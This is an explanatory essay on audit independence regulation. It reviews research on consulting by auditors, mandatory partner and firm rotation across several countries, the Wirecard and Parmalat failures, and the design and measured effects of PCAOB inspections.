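Koh and colleagues studied an earlier period, 1978 to 1980, when the SEC required companies to disclose these fees. Audit firms were then undercutting one another on price, which should have made them more eager to please clients. Yet companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor were less likely to beat forecasts by a suspiciously small margin. Systems work, then the largest category at 25 percent of non-audit fees, was associated with smaller discretionary accruals. The researchers could not rule out that companies wanting good accounts also bought better systems. Reporting did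 not get worse after the SEC dropped the disclosure rule, and share prices rose slightly around the announcements.

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano used research on non-audit services to attack the Act. By her count, 19 of 25 studies gave no reason to think the services harmed audits. She argued that the ban was an old proposal that its supporters promoted by linking it to Enron's collapse, and that Congress passed it in a rush without looking at the research.

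Her count is less decisive than it looks because many of the studies used the same 2001 disclosures and the same rough measures, so they are not 19 independent findings. Some of the best evidence, from Ashbaugh and colleagues and from Kinney and colleagues, appeared in journals in 2003 and 2004, too late for Congress to use. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed her reading of the evidence.

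Few researchers have studied the ban's effect. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* used the sharp fall in nonaudit fees between 2000-2001 and 2004-2005 to identify companies whose auditors had probably been most compromised. Before the ban, those companies had larger discretionary accruals that lowered profit, but not larger ones that raised it. This is weak support for Congress, which was worried about inflated profits.

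### The return of consulting

Three of the five largest audit firms sold or spun off their consulting arms at about the time of the scandals. Ernst & Young sold its consulting arm to Cap Gemini in 2000, PwC sold its own to IBM in 2002, and KPMG's became a separate company, BearingPoint. Andersen Consulting had already won its independence from Arthur Andersen, and Deloitte kept its consultants. Since the late 2000s the four surviving firms have bought many consulting companies, because the ban covers only work for companies that a firm audits.

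The PCAOB worried that this growth would damage audits even if no client bought both services, because partners might neglect auditing for more profitable work or bring a salesman's attitude to it. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018) examined the question in small laboratory markets, comparing auditors who did no consulting with auditors who did. The researchers decided who consulted, so careful companies could not skew the comparison. But a laboratory can hardly reproduce a firm's culture or a partner's career, and those were a large part of the PCAOB's concern.

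In *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4*, a summary of research with Donelson, Ege and Imdieke, Maksymov noted that regulators' concerns about consulting go back to the days when firms sold many of these services to their own audit clients. The team compared restatements at local audit offices before and after their firm bought a consulting company, using other offices as a comparison group. Audits improved when the purchased company worked on enterprise resource planning, the software that large companies use to run their accounts, orders and stock. Audits got worse after purchases of companies whose work was unrelated to auditing. These results fit both sides of the old argument, since knowledge helps when it is relevant to the audit and other consulting competes with the audit for attention.

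Research at the University of Notre Dame also suggests that consulting draws auditors' attention away from audits. *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*, in Notre Dame Business, described a study by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. As audit fees fell, offices concentrated more on selling other services, and more of their clients' accounts turned out to be wrong. Lower audit fees might also have caused the errors directly, by paying for fewer hours of work. According to the Mendoza College of Business, a later study by Beardsley and other colleagues found that audit quality fell once about a quarter of an office's fees from audit clients came from other services. A European company at the 70 percent cap pays 41 percent of its total bill for other services. The cap looks generous by comparison, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because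 one covers a whole office and the other a single client.

Separating auditing from consulting entirely would remove the problem, and audit firms have twice come close to doing so on their own. In 1979 Arthur Andersen's chairman, Harvey Kapnick, proposed splitting the firm because he expected the SEC to force all the large firms to do so. The proposal caused such a row that he retired within weeks. In September 2022 EY's leaders backed a plan to move most of its consulting and much of its tax business into a new company. Their main motive was commercial, because independence rules stopped EY from selling consulting to the large technology companies it audited, such as Amazon, or joining them to sell services to others. The plan collapsed in April 2023, when the leaders of EY's American firm withdrew their support after disagreeing with the consultants about how to divide the tax specialists,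 whom auditors need for checking companies' tax figures.

Firms that kept both their audit and consulting businesses have not always obeyed the ban. In 2019 PwC paid about $8 million to settle an SEC case. The SEC found that PwC had helped design and install software that one audit client used for its financial reporting, and had not properly told other clients' audit committees about its work for them. PwC neither admitted nor denied the findings.

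### Harm or appearance

Research does not show that the services Congress banned damaged audits on a large scale. Kinney and colleagues found no clear link between restatements and the two banned services they could test separately. By the late 1990s, only about 5 percent of public companies were buying information systems work from their auditor. Investors did not seem very concerned either. Frankel and colleagues found that share prices fell when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, but the effect was small, and Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results.

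The best defence of the ban is that these studies could not have detected the most serious harm. If consulting corrupts one audit in 500, it affects about six companies in a sample of 3,074, which is too few to move an average, but one of them could be another Enron. On this view the ban is insurance against a rare disaster, and it costs little if companies can buy the same services from another firm. However, it limits their choice, because only four firms audit most large companies, and a firm that designs a company's systems cannot then audit that company. The case for a ban is strongest where auditors would check their own work and weakest for tax advice, which was associated with fewer restatements. The ban Congress passed roughly follows this distinction, while the EU ban is broader than the evidence supports.

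The later findings are more worrying. They concern how much of an office's income and attention goes to non-audit work, which the American ban does not address. Congress left that to each company's audit committee.

In 2020 the SEC loosened its rules by reducing the number of related companies that an auditor must treat as part of its client, for instance among businesses owned by the same investment fund. American regulators are considering loosening the rules further. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described the plans in July 2026, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). SEC staff will first update their published guidance, then work with the PCAOB to align the two bodies' independence rules. After that the SEC may revisit its own rules, some of which may be out of date, but Hohl expected no proposal before 2027.

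## Rotating audit partners and audit firms

An auditor that sells no consulting can still grow too close to a client. Partners who audit the same company every year get to know its finance staff, and they may stop questioning an accounting method they have approved several times. The firm also has a financial reason to accommodate the client, because a company that stays for decades pays many years of fees.

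Regulators have tried two remedies. Partner rotation requires the audit firm to put a different partner in charge after a set number of years, and firm rotation requires the company to hire a different audit firm. A new partner may take a fresh look at the accounts, but the firm keeps the client and can still expect future fees from it. Firm rotation also limits those fees, so an auditor in the last year of its term has no future audit fees from that client to protect.

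The drawback of both remedies is that new auditors know less about the company. They have to learn how its systems work, which managers tend to be optimistic and where errors have turned up before. Firm rotation loses more of this knowledge, because a new partner in the same firm still has the old files and usually much of the old team.

The benefit of changing auditors depends on how often a company does it and how much more candid new auditors are, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an auditor that has served a company for decades finds 85 percent of material errors and reports 85 percent of those, so audit quality, the share of material errors found and reported, is 72 percent. A new auditor finds only 65 percent in its first year, 75 percent in its second and 85 percent after that, but reports 95 percent of the errors it finds. If the company changes auditors every ten years, audit quality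 averages 78 percent. If it changes every three years, the average is 71 percent, slightly worse than never changing. If new auditors reported 87 percent of the errors they found instead of 95, the average would be 71 percent even with a ten-year limit.

The main limits are as follows.

| Rule | Longest time served | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| United States: lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
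| United States: other partners with a large role in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
| China: partners who sign the audit report | 5 years | 2 years |
| European Union: key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union: audit firm | 10 years; countries may allow 20 or 24 on conditions | 4 years |
| United States: audit firm | No limit | None |

### New partners in the United States

Before Enron, the American accounting profession's own rules already required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after seven years and stay away for two. Sarbanes-Oxley cut the term to five years and extended the limit to the reviewing partner, who checks the work before the firm issues its opinion. In 2003 the SEC required both partners to stay away for five years and set looser limits for other partners. It exempted firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed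 clients, provided that the PCAOB reviews the audit of each listed client at least once every three years.

For years outsiders could not easily study the rule because American audit reports gave only the firm's name. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. According to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, they covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory changes of lead partner between 2008 and 2014.

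They found no evidence that audit quality declined, on average, as a partner's term went on, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. After a change of partner, audits took more hours but clients paid lower fees. Over the new partner's term, hours then fell and fees rose. Audit firms prepared for the change by "shadowing", in which the next lead partner follows the audit before taking charge. The transition was more disruptive, and more likely to affect audit quality, when several members of the team were new to the client at once.

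The lack of an average effect could have two explanations. Partners may not lose their independence within five years, in which case the rule solves a problem that hardly exists. Or the rule may work by ending each partner's term before the problem starts. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because no lead partner in the sample could legally stay for ten or fifteen years. Audit firms do bear much of the cost of rotation, since they work more hours for less money and pay for shadowing. Audit quality might have fallen if they had spent less on the handover.

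Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, used public letters to identify partner changes instead. SEC staff regularly write to companies with questions about their reports, and some companies copy their audit partner by name when they reply. A new name on later letters suggests that the partner has changed. Misstatements did not become more or less frequent after a new partner arrived, compared with companies that kept their partner, but companies discovered and announced more restatements. The likeliest explanation is that new partners found mistakes their predecessors had missed or tolerated.

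Companies also recorded larger valuation allowances on deferred tax after the change. A company that has lost money can often use the loss to reduce later tax bills, and it records the expected saving as an asset. If it may not earn enough profit to use the saving, it must reduce the asset by an allowance. The amount depends heavily on managers' forecasts, so a larger allowance is a plausible sign that a new partner was more sceptical.

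The weakness of this method is that only 6 percent of companies that receive SEC letters name their audit partner in the correspondence, according to a figure from Laurion and colleagues cited in later research. Those companies may not be typical, and the SEC had just questioned all of them, which could itself lead an auditor to look harder.

*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, by a team including Matthew Sherwood and Huimin Li, is less favourable to rotation. The team found 171 compulsory changes of partner by searching companies' SEC filings by hand, CPA Practice Advisor reported. It compared them with several control groups and found no material improvement in audit quality. The only statistically significant result, which the researchers called somewhat limited, was that accounts may be more likely to contain a material error after a rotation, particularly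 if the audit firm was fairly new to the client. That fits the idea that rotation loses knowledge, because a newer firm has less knowledge of the client to pass on to the next partner.

The American studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. A new partner can uncover an old error while missing a new one, so a researcher who looks only at average audit quality may see no change. Laurion and colleagues separated the year an error occurred from the year it was found, which let them observe the effect of a new partner's fresh look directly.

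### Audit adjustments in China

China adopted partner rotation in 2003, the year after Sarbanes-Oxley. Its Ministry of Finance also collected companies' profits before and after the audit, data that are rarely available elsewhere. A difference between the two, called an audit adjustment, shows that the auditor found an error and made the company correct it, whereas restatements reveal only errors that auditors missed.

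Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used these data to study the rule and found that auditors made more adjustments in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first year. ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, reported that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. Chinese auditors often adjust accounts in ordinary years too, so that share means little alone, but the increase around rotations is good evidence that the rule changed what auditors did.

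The increase before the handover is more interesting, because a departing partner knows that a colleague will soon read the files and may find anything they let pass. Partner rotation may therefore work partly as a review by the successor. That effect would be weaker if the two partners were friends, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school reported concerns that close ties between outgoing and incoming auditors make the rule less effective.

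A partner in China may also go back to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that clients whose accounts had been adjusted heavily just before the two years ended were more likely to get their former partner back, and that returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably. This suggests that some companies used the short gap to escape a stricter auditor, although busy audit firms also had innocent reasons to send back a partner who knew the company. The American gap of five years makes such a return harder, since the client must first accept another partner for a full term.

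The Chinese results may not fully apply to the United States. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and shareholder lawsuits, so rotation may have had less to improve.

### Putting the partner's name on record

Rotation limited how long a partner could serve a client, but investors still could not tell who the partner was. In 2009 the PCAOB asked whether partners should sign audit reports in their own names, as they did in several other countries. It argued that signing makes people feel responsible, as requiring chief executives to certify their accounts is supposed to do. The names would also let investors and audit committees follow a partner's record across clients.

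*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright, 2019) describes how the PCAOB scaled back this plan over six years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, supported signatures. Audit firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that an audit is a team effort. They also feared lawsuits, because a partner named in the audit report might become personally liable for errors in a company's share offering. In 2011 the PCAOB proposed instead that the report name the partner without a personal signature. In 2015 it moved the name from the report to a separate document, Form AP, which the audit firm files with the PCAOB within 35 days. Steven Harris, a Board member who had wanted signatures, called this a compromise. The rule took effect for audit reports issued on or after January 31, 2017.

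Cunningham and colleagues tested whether audits improved in the first year. A simple comparison with the year before suggested that several measures of audit quality had changed and fees had risen. Something other than the rule might have caused these changes, so the researchers also compared affected companies with two control groups.

The first control group consisted of companies whose audit partner was already public. Some large companies introduce the partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and post a recording or transcript on their websites. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large companies and found 167 that had named the partner in this way in 2016. If naming partners makes them more careful, audits should have improved more at the other companies, whose partners were public for the first time. The regression was:

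Quality = α₀ + α₁POST + α₂UNIDENTIFIED + α₃(POST × UNIDENTIFIED) + controls + ε

POST equals 1 in the first year of the rule and 0 in the year before. UNIDENTIFIED equals 1 if the partner's name was not public before the rule. The coefficient α₃ is the additional change at companies whose partners lost their anonymity. The equation also allows for fixed differences between companies. The second control group consisted of companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect.

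Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect. On the ninth, companies whose partners were newly named recorded bad news in their profits more promptly, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 percent compared with companies whose partners were already public, but not compared with companies that had reported just before the deadline. The researchers calculated that they could have missed effects of up to a third of a standard deviation on the eight measures, so a small improvement remains possible.

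The one-year test was too short to count restatements, because companies took 786 days on average to announce one after the start of the period in which the accounts were wrong. The researchers instead used a statistical score for the likelihood of misstatement. Partners may also behave differently once investors have several years of records to compare.

Research from abroad is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found better audits and higher fees in Britain after partners began signing in 2009, while a study of a similar rule in the Netherlands found no substantial change. American partners do not sign, so the United States has never tested the psychological effect that the PCAOB first hoped signing would have. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) noted that early research had found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published the forms.

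### The American proposal to rotate firms

Congress considered firm rotation when it wrote Sarbanes-Oxley but ordered a study instead. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that the large audit firms it surveyed expected the first year of a new audit to cost over 20 percent more. Most large companies and audit firms thought the costs of compulsory rotation would exceed the benefits. The office concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, and advised waiting to see how the Act's other reforms worked. Much of its evidence was the opinion of companies that would pay for rotation and of firms that would lose clients.

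The PCAOB returned to the idea on August 16, 2011, in a concept release, which asks for public comment before a regulator drafts any rule. PCAOB (2011) described firm rotation as one possible way to improve auditors' independence, objectivity and scepticism. The Board was considering a ten-year limit, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB explores mandatory audit firm rotation* (2011). In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011), the Board's chairman, James Doty, called the client's payment of the auditor a "fundamental conflict" and said rotation could counterbalance it. He acknowledged considerable practical difficulties.

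The Board received about 700 comment letters. Thomson Reuters (2015) reported that the vast majority challenged its premise. *Audit Firm Perspective on Audit Firm Rotation and Enhancing Independence* examined the letters of 15 accounting firms and found that they gave much the same reasons for opposing rotation. Most of their alternatives involved strengthening the client's audit committee. This would have left the firms' business largely unchanged, but it was also consistent with the role that Sarbanes-Oxley gave those committees. Compulsory rotation overrides the committee's judgement even when it has good reason to keep its auditor.

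Another objection came from psychology. Thomson Reuters described an experimental study by academics who argued that auditors who keep moving between clients may find it hard to believe that a particular manager is dishonest, and so would be less likely to put in a high level of effort than auditors who had dealt with the same manager for longer. Familiarity can therefore make an auditor either more suspicious or more trusting, depending on what the auditor has seen.

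Members of Congress moved against the proposal before the Board had drafted a rule. Representatives Robert Hurt, a Republican, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the 2012 ban on firm rotation for "emerging growth companies" to all listed companies. In the Congressional Record (2013), Hurt said that the bill would "eliminate the threat of mandatory audit firm rotation". Meeks told the House that firm rotation was unworkable, would cause significant disruption and was not supported by data, according to Hamilton (2013), a legal blogger. He saw some merit in rotation but thought the rule on rotating partners already provided that benefit. Another supporter of the bill argued that firm rotation would weaken audits in a new firm's first years and discourage companies from going public.

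The House passed the bill on July 8, 2013, by 321 votes to 62. The Accountant reported that no Republican voted against it and 110 Democrats voted for it. The bill would also have ordered another study of rotation within a year, according to *House Report 113-142*. The Senate never passed it, but the PCAOB could see from the House vote how little support a rule would have. In February 2014, Doty said that the Board had no active project on term limits for audit firms.

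Meeks was right that the United States had little data, since no American rule had ever forced companies to change audit firms. The closest case was the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which left its clients needing new auditors. Old errors then came to light at those clients, which is evidence that a new firm's fresh look helps, though investors and regulators were also examining the companies much more closely than usual. Some academics thought the PCAOB had given up on rotation too soon. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reported on professors who praised the Board for worrying that long service creates a strong bond with the client, and who believed their own study supported reconsidering rotation.

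### The European rule

While the PCAOB was backing away from firm rotation, the European Union adopted it. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed in 2011 that companies change their audit firm every six years, or every nine if two firms audited them jointly. Negotiations raised the limit to ten years in the 2014 regulation that also capped consulting fees. After its term, a firm cannot audit the same company again for four years.

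Member states may let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it holds a public tender, in which other firms can bid for the audit. They may allow up to 24 years if two or more firms audit the company jointly. A tender makes the current firm compete and lets the audit committee see what others would do, but the firm may win again and keep its fees. A joint audit brings in a second firm that can challenge the first, and it may give a smaller firm experience with a large client.

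The options led to different rules across Europe. Italy kept its older limit of nine years, and the Netherlands allowed ten without an extension. Britain, then still a member, chose ten years, or 20 with a tender. France, which already required many companies to have joint auditors, let them stay for up to 24 years. Poland set a limit of five years in 2017 and then went back to ten. A multinational group may therefore have to replace a bank subsidiary's auditor in one country years before its parent company's auditor in another. Large groups usually prefer a single audit firm, so the shortest limit can influence decisions in other countries.

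The rule took effect in June 2016, with transition periods for the oldest relationships. Companies whose auditor had served 20 years or more by June 2014 could not renew its appointment after June 2020, and those with 11 to 20 years had until June 2023. It is hard to credit any change in audit quality to rotation, even though staggered deadlines normally help researchers isolate a rule's effect. The first deadline fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when company accounts were unusually uncertain, and the same regulation also introduced the consulting cap and longer audit reports.

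The Commission had also hoped to reduce the dominance of the four largest firms. Forced changes create openings for other firms, but most large companies believe that only the big four have the staff and international networks they need. One of the four is the current auditor and must leave, and another may be doing consulting work that the regulation prohibits an auditor from doing. The company may have only two realistic bidders, and sometimes one. In Britain, firm rotation mostly moved clients among the big four. The Competition and Markets Authority found in 2019 that they still audited 97 percent of the 350 largest listed companies, several years after regulators had begun requiring regular tenders.

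### Evidence from Italy and South Korea

Italy has the longest experience of firm rotation. It introduced the rule in the 1970s, and a listed company can appoint its auditor for at most three three-year terms. Italian companies reported their auditors' hours and fees to the market regulator, and Mara Cameran, Jere Francis, Antonio Marra and Angela Pettinicchio used these figures to test the main arguments about cost and effort.

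Cameran and colleagues found that audit firms did not cut hours or quality in their final year with a client, despite fears that they would neglect a client they were about to lose. They did charge somewhat more than usual. The new firm then charged about a sixth less than the old one while working about a sixth more hours than normal, and made up for the discount with higher fees in later years. Audited profits were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in the years that followed. The researchers concluded that rotation was costly and saw no improvement in return.

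Charging a low initial fee is a familiar way to win an audit client, and firm rotation makes every company a new client once every nine years. Low initial fees might weaken independence in the early years, because a firm that starts at a loss needs to keep the client long enough to recover its money.

A separate study by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that Italian auditors became more conservative in the final three-year term. They may have known the company better by then, or they may no longer have needed to please the client to win another appointment, which is the effect Doty hoped for. Both explanations predict better audits late in the nine years, so the timing alone is not enough to choose between them.

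The Italian rule failed in the well-known case of Parmalat, a dairy company that had to replace its auditor, Grant Thornton, in 1999. Deloitte took over the group audit, but Parmalat's managers kept Grant Thornton as auditor of some subsidiaries, among them a Cayman Islands company called Bonlat, and moved much of the fraud there. In December 2003 Bank of America said that a Bonlat account supposedly holding almost €4 billion did not exist. The case shows that companies can easily evade a rule about the parent company's auditor if the old firm can continue to audit the subsidiaries, and that a new firm can miss a very large fraud for several years.

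South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms after six years from 2006, and dropped the rule about four years later. Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett compared companies that had to change with similar companies that had changed voluntarily or had kept their auditor for a long time before the rule. Discretionary accruals, their measure of audit quality, did not change significantly. Audit fees were higher under the rule than before it, though new auditors charged less than continuing ones. Fees and audit hours also rose at companies that had not yet had to change, so the rule seems to have affected the whole market, though Korea's accounting reforms of the same period could explain part of that rise. The government later had the regulator periodically assign auditors to listed companies instead.

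The Italian and Korean evidence weighs against firm rotation as a way to improve the average audit. But like the research on consulting, it cannot show whether the rule prevents rare, very large frauds.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. Ernst & Young (EY) had audited it for about a decade and approved its accounts each year through 2018. Much of the company's reported profit came from partner businesses in Asia, and the cash they generated was supposedly held in accounts run by a trustee. After the Financial Times published evidence that some of this business was fictitious, Wirecard hired KPMG in late 2019 to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the business or the cash existed. In June EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency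 a week later.

An auditor is ordinarily supposed to confirm a bank balance directly with the bank. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots supplied by the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive its auditors.

KPMG's work supports the case for a fresh look, because a firm with no history at the company asked for original evidence and refused to accept substitutes. But KPMG had instructions to test specific allegations, which a newly appointed auditor would not have had. When Deloitte took over Parmalat's audit in the normal way, the fraud continued for more than four years.

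A strict ten-year limit would also have made little difference to the date of discovery. If EY had left after the 2018 accounts, a new firm would have started with the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to sign. The six-year limit that the Commission first proposed might have brought in a new firm around 2015, when the company was much smaller.

Germany nevertheless tightened its rules. A law that took effect in July 2021 removed the option of extending the ten-year limit through a tender or a joint audit. It also cut the responsible partner's term from seven years to five, restricted the consulting auditors may do for their clients and raised auditors' liability. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from accepting new audits of listed companies, banks and insurers for two years. During that time, a large German company that had to replace Deloitte, KPMG or PwC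 could choose between only two of the big four.

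## Government inspection of auditors

Rotation relies on a new auditor to notice what the old one missed, but the new auditor, unlike a government inspector, also depends on the client for fees. Until 2002, the firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another in a peer review scheme run by the profession. A few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche finished a peer review of Arthur Andersen and gave its quality-control system a clean report. Congress then gave the job of reviewing audit firms to the PCAOB, which began inspections in 2003.

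### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies registered with the SEC, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. In 2024 the firms inspected annually were the six largest American firms and, by the PCAOB's count, eight others. Accounting Today reported that in 2025 the PCAOB inspected over 200 firms, 70 of them abroad, and reviewed more than 880 audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers.

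Inspectors choose most of the audits they review for signs of a heightened risk of error. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they consider economic trends, the client's industry and size, the audit partner and the firm's inspection history. They pick the rest at random, so no partner can be sure of avoiding inspection. The firm has no say in the choice.

Inspectors then review parts of each audit, usually the complex or important ones. In Deloitte's 2025 inspection, they looked at the testing of revenue in 51 of the 64 audits they chose (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). They read the work papers, which record what the auditors tested, what they found and why they accepted it, and they interview the team. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still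 have doubts, they raise them in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing.

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. The Board sets out its findings in a report on each audit firm.

| Part of the report | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
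| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, with a letter in place of each company's name | Anyone |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules | Anyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including any the firm found itself | Anyone |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality-control system | The firm and regulators; the public only if the firm does not satisfy the Board within 12 months |

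The 12-month limit in the last row comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It gives a firm a strong reason to fix its problems, since the Board must then keep them private permanently, but investors seldom learn what was wrong. The Board first made a Big Four firm's problems public in 2011, when it released criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection.

A firm has 30 days to object to a draft report, and the Board may change it. Once the Board has approved the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review a finding before the public sees it.

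Inspectors may also refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff, the SEC or other authorities. An inspection deficiency does not itself establish a violation. The Board has to do that in a separate proceeding, which normally stays private until it ends. It can then fine the firm or its staff, bar individuals from working on audits of listed companies, or cancel the firm's registration, which ends its business with those companies.

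### Why the deficiency rate is not an average

Most people who follow inspections look at the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with a finding in Part I.A. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that trends in deficiencies and comparisons with other firms helped them judge their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

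The rate is a misleading estimate of how often a firm's audits fall short, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to be deficient. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 companies. Of these, 100 are risky, and 40 percent of their audits are deficient. The other 900 are straightforward, and 10 percent of their audits are deficient. The firm therefore has 130 deficient audits, or 13 percent. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 12 straightforward ones, they should find about 20 deficient audits out of 60, and the Board will publish a rate of 34 percent. If they choose 30 of each the next year, the rate will fall to 25 percent even though the firm's audits are no better.

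The mix of risk-based and random selections varies from year to year. At the firms that the Board inspects annually, 85 percent of selections in 2018 were risk-based and 15 percent random, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). In 2019 the shares were 71 and 22 percent, and a new team that studied particular topics across several firms chose the other 7 percent. The deficiency rate was 26 percent in 2018 and 25 percent in 2019, but those totals don't show whether audit quality changed.

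In 2015 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, wondered whether more random selection would show "how pervasive audit deficiencies may be" (Whitehouse 2015). It would help, but a random sample of ordinary size still gives an imprecise estimate. If inspectors found 3 deficient audits in a random 60, the firm's true deficiency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. Random selection would also send inspectors to more routine audits, where they would find fewer problems to correct. The Board says its reports are not meant as a "balanced report card".

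### Evidence from auditors abroad

The PCAOB must inspect foreign firms that audit SEC-registered companies, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Researchers looking for auditors that the Board had not inspected therefore found them abroad.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began. The improvement appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

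None of the three measures is reliable alone, but together they are more persuasive because all three moved, and only after inspections started. The main doubt is that countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that affected audits in the same years.

The benefits reached companies that American law does not cover. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing. Audits of these companies improved after their auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement that came from expecting one. An audit firm that tightens training or supervision for its American-listed clients is likely to do the same for its other clients.

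In a 2015 draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied whether better audits changed what businesses did. The companies in his main group had no SEC obligations, but each had an auditor that was subject to inspection because it also worked for at least one SEC-registered client. He matched these companies with similar ones in the same country whose auditors had no such client. Because the public learned of an inspection on average 863 days after it ended, he could study the inspection and its disclosure separately.

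The quality of the companies' accounts, measured by accruals, improved soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment did not change until the PCAOB published its report. Long-term debt then rose from about 8.0 to 8.9 percent of assets and investment from 4.6 to 5.1 percent. The effects were larger at companies that had trouble raising money and at clients of firms outside the Big Four. Shroff concluded that lenders and investors responded to learning that the PCAOB had inspected the auditor. Another possible explanation is that they took two years to notice that the accounts were better, though he pointed out that earlier studies linked better accounts to investment within a year. He warned that the results probably do not carry over to American companies, which already borrowed and invested more and faced stricter regulators.

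China was the most important country to keep inspectors out. For more than a decade its government would not let the PCAOB examine work papers in mainland China, or in Hong Kong for companies with mainland business, while Chinese companies raised large sums on American exchanges. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A later law shortened the period to two years.

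After years of unsuccessful negotiation, the threat led the Chinese authorities to sign an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. That autumn, PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. This was a worse result than almost any large American firm had received, though eight audits selected for risk cannot show how common deficiencies are in Chinese audits generally. In December 2022 the Board announced that it had full access. China's government could still withdraw that access, so the Board has to keep the arrangement working. According to PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026), the Board's chairman visited regulators in mainland China and Hong Kong in October 2026.

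### Evidence from the United States

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted earnings more once the PCAOB began inspecting auditors, by measuring how strongly share prices reacted to earnings surprises. Inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. The Big Four had limited inspections in 2003, all large audit firms had full ones from 2004, and smaller firms had theirs over the following three years. A company's year-end then determined when it first published accounts audited under the new system.

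For large auditors, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose large foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Relative to that group, the price reaction to earnings surprises rose by almost 20 percent. If a surprise worth 1 percent of the share price had moved the price by 2 percent, it would now move it by nearly 2.4 percent. The increase became statistically significant after the Board released its first reports and grew after the full inspections. For small auditors, Gipper and colleagues avoided foreign comparisons by comparing companies whose auditor had already had its first inspection with those whose auditor was still waiting. The price reaction also rose in that test.

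Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley are the most obvious alternative explanation for the effect. The auditor's check on internal controls cannot account for it, because Gipper and colleagues found that the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from that rule. Former Andersen clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors after Enron, did not drive it either. However, the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and his co-author Leuz an adviser, but the Board did not fund the work.

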